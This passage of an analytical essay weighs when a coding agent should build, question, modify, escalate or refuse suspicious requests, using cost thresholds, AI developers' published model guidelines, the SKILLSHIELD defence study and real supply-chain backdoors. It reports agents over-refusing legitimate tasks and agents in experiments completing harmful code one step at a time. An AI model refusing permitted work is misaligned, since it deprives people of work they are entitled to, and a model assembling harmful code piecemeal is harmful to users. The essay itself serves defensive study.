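If refusing an honest request wastes $500 of work and refusing a malicious one prevents $100,000 of damage, refusing makes sense when the chance of malice is above about 0.5%. An alarm with a 3% chance of being real would therefore justify stopping the change, but one with a one-in-11,000 chance would not.

Asking a question costs much less than refusing. If a question takes $5 of an honest developer's time and always stops an attacker, the threshold falls to about one in 20,000. On these figures, even the prototype's alarms would justify a question.

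The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why an agent might respond differently to two changes it finds equally suspicious. A malicious auto-updater can reach every user of a program, while a change to a button's colour usually can't do much harm. An agent should therefore need less suspicion to question the updater, even if the two requests look equally ordinary.

L includes only the loss that the response prevents. A coding agent that refuses to write a simple program may prevent very little, because an attacker may write it by hand or ask another model. A reviewing agent can often prevent more, because rejecting a pull request can keep the code out of a project that people already trust.

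Disturbing honest people also does more harm the more often it happens. Lamb and colleagues warn that developers won't tolerate noisy alerts and that security engineers respond more slowly when most alerts are false alarms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, raises a similar concern that users may get into the habit of approving everything if agents keep asking for permission. The requests would then take up users' time without protecting anyone.

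### Asking someone who might lie

An attacker can answer a question with a plausible lie, so asking may stop only a share q of attacks. The threshold for asking then becomes c / (c + qL). If q is 10%, the threshold in the example rises from one in 20,000 to about one in 2,000. That is still a tenth of the threshold for refusing, but the prototype's alarms would no longer justify a question. If every attacker can lie successfully, q is zero and asking only wastes honest people's time.

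An answer's value depends on how much harder it is for a dishonest requester to give than for an honest one. Suppose 95% of honest requesters and 90% of dishonest ones can explain convincingly why a crash reporter needs an outside server. A convincing explanation then lowers the odds of malice by only about 5%. If the agent instead asks for a contract with a crash-reporting company, and 95% of honest requesters but only 10% of dishonest ones can produce one that passes a check, a valid contract lowers the odds by almost 90%.

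It is better for the agent to ask who owns the server that will receive the reports, and whether it may name that owner in the privacy notice, than to ask "Is this for a legitimate purpose?", which is nearly useless. A dishonest requester could still lie about the owner, but the lie would then appear in a public document that users and journalists can check.

The agent can also ask someone other than whoever wrote the request. If an attacker has planted a ticket in a company's system, the developer who gave it to the agent may be honest but as deceived as the agent. OpenAI's Spec has a similar example, in which a user tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company's internal website, which include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask the user to confirm those steps. The user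 can then check with the IT department, so the answer doesn't come from whoever altered the page.

### Comparing the responses

An agent can ask, build a safer version, pass the request to a person or refuse. Several of these may be better than doing nothing, so the agent has to compare them with each other. If a response costs an honest requester c and prevents a share s of the loss from a malicious request, its expected cost is

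(1 − p)c + p(1 − s)L.

The table keeps L at $100,000. It assumes that a question costs $5 and prevents 10% of the loss, a safer version costs $50 and prevents 80%, and a refusal costs $500 and prevents all of it.

| Probability of malice | Build as requested | Ask | Safer version | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 | $6 | $50 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $95 | $70 | $500 |
| 3 in 100 | $3,000 | $2,705 | $649 | $485 |

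On these assumptions, the agent should build what the requester wants when malice is very unlikely, build a safer version when it is somewhat more likely, and refuse once the probability of malice reaches a little over 2%. Other numbers would move these thresholds, but a safer version often has an advantage because it prevents much of the harm and still gives an honest team the feature.

A coding agent could build a safer version of the suspicious crash reporter described earlier, one that sends only the error type, the program and system versions, and the part of the program that failed. The reporter would be off until the user turned it on, and it would ignore any instructions in the server's reply. The privacy notice would name the recipient of the data. The agent would tell the team that it had left out the file names and ask why they were needed. A safer updater would check a digital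 signature before installing anything.

Some of these precautions are worth taking even if the agent is certain the team is honest. Notepad++'s developers meant no harm, but attackers exploited the missing check in their updater. A signature check adds little work and protects an honest team from other people's malice. An agent reviewing a change can require the same precautions before accepting it.

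Passing the request to a person helps if that person knows more than the agent or has the authority to investigate. Suppose an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100. At a 3% chance of malice, passing the change on would be cheaper than refusing it if the reviewer caught more than about 87% of attacks. The experiments on human reviewers described earlier suggest that they catch a smaller share of subtle flaws, although they may do better on openly malicious code when they know what to look for.

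The reviewer needs more than a request for approval. Datadog's alerts include a link to the pull request, the model's verdict and reasons, instructions for investigating, and notes on common false alarms. The reviewer still has to check the model's reasons against the code.

An agent should also be careful about whom it alerts. OpenAI's rules bar models from acting on their own initiative as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. An agent that suspects a ticket is malicious can tell the developer who assigned it, but under these rules it shouldn't decide by itself to contact the police. The restriction is reasonable when most suspicions are false, but it leaves the agent few options if the developer is the attacker.

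### Is there a safe middle ground?

In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) protect coding agents by adding sets of security instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before work begins. Every set starts with the rule that once the agent determines a request is harmful, it must refuse the whole request and must not rewrite it into a "safe" version.

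They give their reasons in the prompt that a model uses to write the rest of the instructions. An agent that tries to help by replacing a malicious web address with a harmless one still demonstrates the dangerous capability, fulfils part of the harmful aim and leaves code that the requester can easily point back at the real target. They conclude that there is "no safe middle ground" between refusing a harmful request and carrying out a legitimate one.

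This argument is convincing when the harm is the main point of the request. Ransomware that locks only a test folder needs little more work to become real ransomware. The argument is weaker for a crash reporter, because ordinary crash reporters are easy to get and an attacker gains little from one more. The attacker would also need a second change to add the missing file names to the team's program, and a reviewer should notice the suspicious field more easily when it is almost the only thing in the diff. However, agents in Steinberg and Gal's experiment routinely completed harmful sequences one small step at a time, so the second change might get through as well.

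The rule also applies only after the agent has determined that a request is harmful, so it doesn't settle what to do when the chance of malice is 1%. Refusing every such request would turn away 99 honest people for each attacker, while accepting them all would mean building whatever the attacker wanted. A safer version of what was requested is most useful here, so Wu and colleagues' argument conflicts with that approach less than it first appears to.

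Their experiments don't settle the disagreement. They tested six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful tasks for coding agents. Without the instructions, 67.4% of attacks that required the agent to run something harmful succeeded. A single set of instructions covering all 27 types of attack reduced this to 43.6% when a model wrote the instructions from known attacks, and to 40.1% when the model also used records of agents' past failures. Instructions written for one type of attack reduced it to 14.5% and 10.1% respectively, but the operator has to know in advance which type to expect.

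The main comparisons were with unprotected agents and with other defenses, such as filters and runtime monitors, but none was with a policy of building safer versions. In a separate test on one model, removing the opening refusal rule changed the attack success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded slightly less often without it. This doesn't disprove the argument for outright refusal, because the rest of the instructions came from a prompt that contained the same argument.

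Refusals also explain only part of the improvement. With the broad instructions based on past failures, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 0.1% of the harmful tasks, but 92.5% of its attempts failed. We can't tell from these results how well the agent would have done with a rule that allowed partial help.

The instructions had little effect on ordinary work in most cases. Instructions based on known attacks led the models to refuse an average of 0.11% to 0.14% of 731 legitimate software tasks. Instructions based on past failures, which describe signs of harmful intent more broadly, were less predictable. One set made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% for the equivalent set based on known attacks. Wu and colleagues measured only refusals, not whether the agents could complete the work. The tasks were also general software work, so the results may not apply to legitimate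 features that closely resemble attacks.

Steinberg and Gal's results give some support to both sides. When asked directly, the Claude models mostly refused, while OpenAI's models more often wrote a safer version. The Claude models produced fewer exploitable applications, so refusal may be more reliable when the harm is plain, although the models differed in other ways too. Given the three separate tickets, the agents almost never refused, so any protection had to come from how they wrote the code.

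### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to give most people the benefit of the doubt. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a model that can't tell what a user intends should typically assume good intentions and comply, unless another rule forbids it. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it, since the question is only geometry and mentioning a bomb isn't evidence of a plan. Asking whether the user means to build the bomb would break the rules. But if the user says they are building one and need to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse the same calculation.

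OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model rarely knows a user's intent, what the user will do with an answer or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. A user who hides a harmful purpose will therefore often get the same help as an honest one. OpenAI accepts this for much ordinary information. For example, it wants models to tell shopkeepers about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could ask the same question, and it relies on its usage policies to deal with later misuse.

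For dual-use information that could do more damage, the Spec tells models to give neutral facts without detailed instructions. It also mentions "safe completion" as an alternative to refusal for some kinds of request. This may resemble its answer to someone who asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, in which the model declines to give instructions but offers to explain general engineering steps used in harmless devices.

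This is harder with software because a program with missing steps may not run, whereas an explanation can stay useful without the details. A coding agent has to leave out a whole function or field and make sure the rest still works, as in the safer crash reporter.

The Spec calls for more caution about actions than about information. When an agent doesn't know what a user wants, it should try to minimise irreversible harm, and if the source of an instruction is unclear, it should ask before taking a consequential step. It should also consider whether the destination of any data is trustworthy and whether the task requires that data. For example, an agent could ask, "Do you want to send the names of recent files to this address?" This lets the agent confirm the task without accusing anyone, and the answer may also reveal something about the purpose.

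*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, also warns against excessive suspicion. The mistakes it lists include refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intent without good reason and failing to consider alternatives to refusal. It also criticises unnecessary questions during simple tasks.

The constitution allows a model to help with only part of a request, but the model must be open about doing so, though it doesn't have to give its reasons. This would rule out quietly weakening a crash reporter and letting the team believe it was complete. An attacker would learn from this openness which part is missing, but an attacker who reads the code would find that out anyway.

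If two people send identical words in identical circumstances, an agent has no basis for treating them differently, so it is in effect choosing one policy for everyone who might send those words. If N people send them, refusing them all harms the honest senders by N(1 − p)c and prevents a loss of NpL from the malicious ones. N cancels out, so the threshold for refusing is the same as for one person. Thinking about the whole group still helps the agent consider the many honest people who might send the request, as well as the attacker, who is easier to imagine.

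Anthropic's rule on biological weapons follows this reasoning. Claude should withhold serious help even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the harm from helping the wrong person (L) is so large that even a very small chance of it (p) justifies refusing. Most software changes could do far less damage, so the same reasoning usually favours helping.

Context can change who is likely to be in the group. Anthropic lets Claude give sensitive medical information more readily if the operator says it works with intensive-care teams, and expects more caution if the operator wants every user treated as an anonymous member of the public. In a coding tool, a private repository with a few known developers would probably justify more trust than a website open to everyone.

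A predictable policy can also change who sends the request. If an agent accepts any feature labelled "crash diagnostics", more attackers will use that label and p will rise. The agent needs to consider who would send the request after attackers have learned how it responds.

OpenAI gives some users more access after checking who they are. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI's programme reduces refusals for verified security workers but still blocks stealing credentials and deploying malware. According to The Next Web, access to another OpenAI security programme, Daybreak, depends on identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. These checks are better evidence than a typed claim of authorisation, and could reduce the refusals that frustrated the student defenders described earlier. They are less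 useful for detecting a deceptive ticket, because a verified, honest developer could still pass one to an agent.

All these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation.

### Limiting harm without knowing the motive

An agent needs to know less about a requester's motive if the change can do little harm. One way to limit the harm is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. The crash reporter could run separately from the photo editor, with no access to the user's documents and permission to contact only one server. If someone had hidden code in it to send those documents elsewhere, the code would fail.

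Coding agents need similar limits. OpenAI's Spec calls for an agreed scope that sets out what an agent may do, which tools it may use and when it must stop. If the agent in the myNetwork incident had been able to reach only the simulated network, its mistaken belief about the test would not have endangered a real project.

Least privilege can't prevent the misuse of access that a program needs. A security scanner has to read many private files, and an auto-updater has to install new code. Restricting either one too much would make it useless.

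Reproducible builds protect a later stage. A build is reproducible if different people can turn the same source code into bit-for-bit identical releases. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare the result with the official version. This comparison would probably have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the attackers inserted it during the build.

Rebuilding a program from source would not reveal malicious code that was already in the source. It might also have missed the XZ backdoor, because anyone who built the program from the official archive would have used the same altered script. To catch it, they would also have needed to compare the archive with the public code.

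If a second person must approve each change, a single stolen account or careless reviewer is not enough for an attacker. Jia Tan could add the test files to XZ without anyone else's approval. But Lamb and colleagues say that even organisations with two-person review could easily miss an attack like the one on tj-actions. The attacker used a stolen access token for the project's automated account, made the commit look like the work of a familiar updating tool and disguised the link to the harmful code. The attacker also moved the project's version labels to the malicious commit, so an approval rule would have to protect those labels too.

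If two reviewers independently miss an attack with probability m each, both miss it with probability m². In the 2013 experiment described earlier, the average reviewer missed roughly 64% of the flaws. Two such independent reviewers would both miss about 41%. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would read the same description and the second might trust the first. Two copies of the same AI model are likely to be even less independent.

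Releasing an update gradually can limit the damage when all these checks fail. The malicious cPGuard update reached about 2,950 servers in just over 70 minutes. If the company's system had sent each update to 1% of customers and then waited a day, someone might have noticed the problem while it affected only a few dozen servers. But the delay would also leave customers exposed for longer when they needed an urgent security fix, and it wouldn't help if an attacker had the authority to skip it.

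None of these measures controls what people do with data they are entitled to receive. A team could build a crash reporter with minimal access, release it reproducibly with two approvals and then sell the reports. Collecting less data would leave the team less to sell. Deleting the reports after 30 days would help too, but users would have to trust the same team to delete them.
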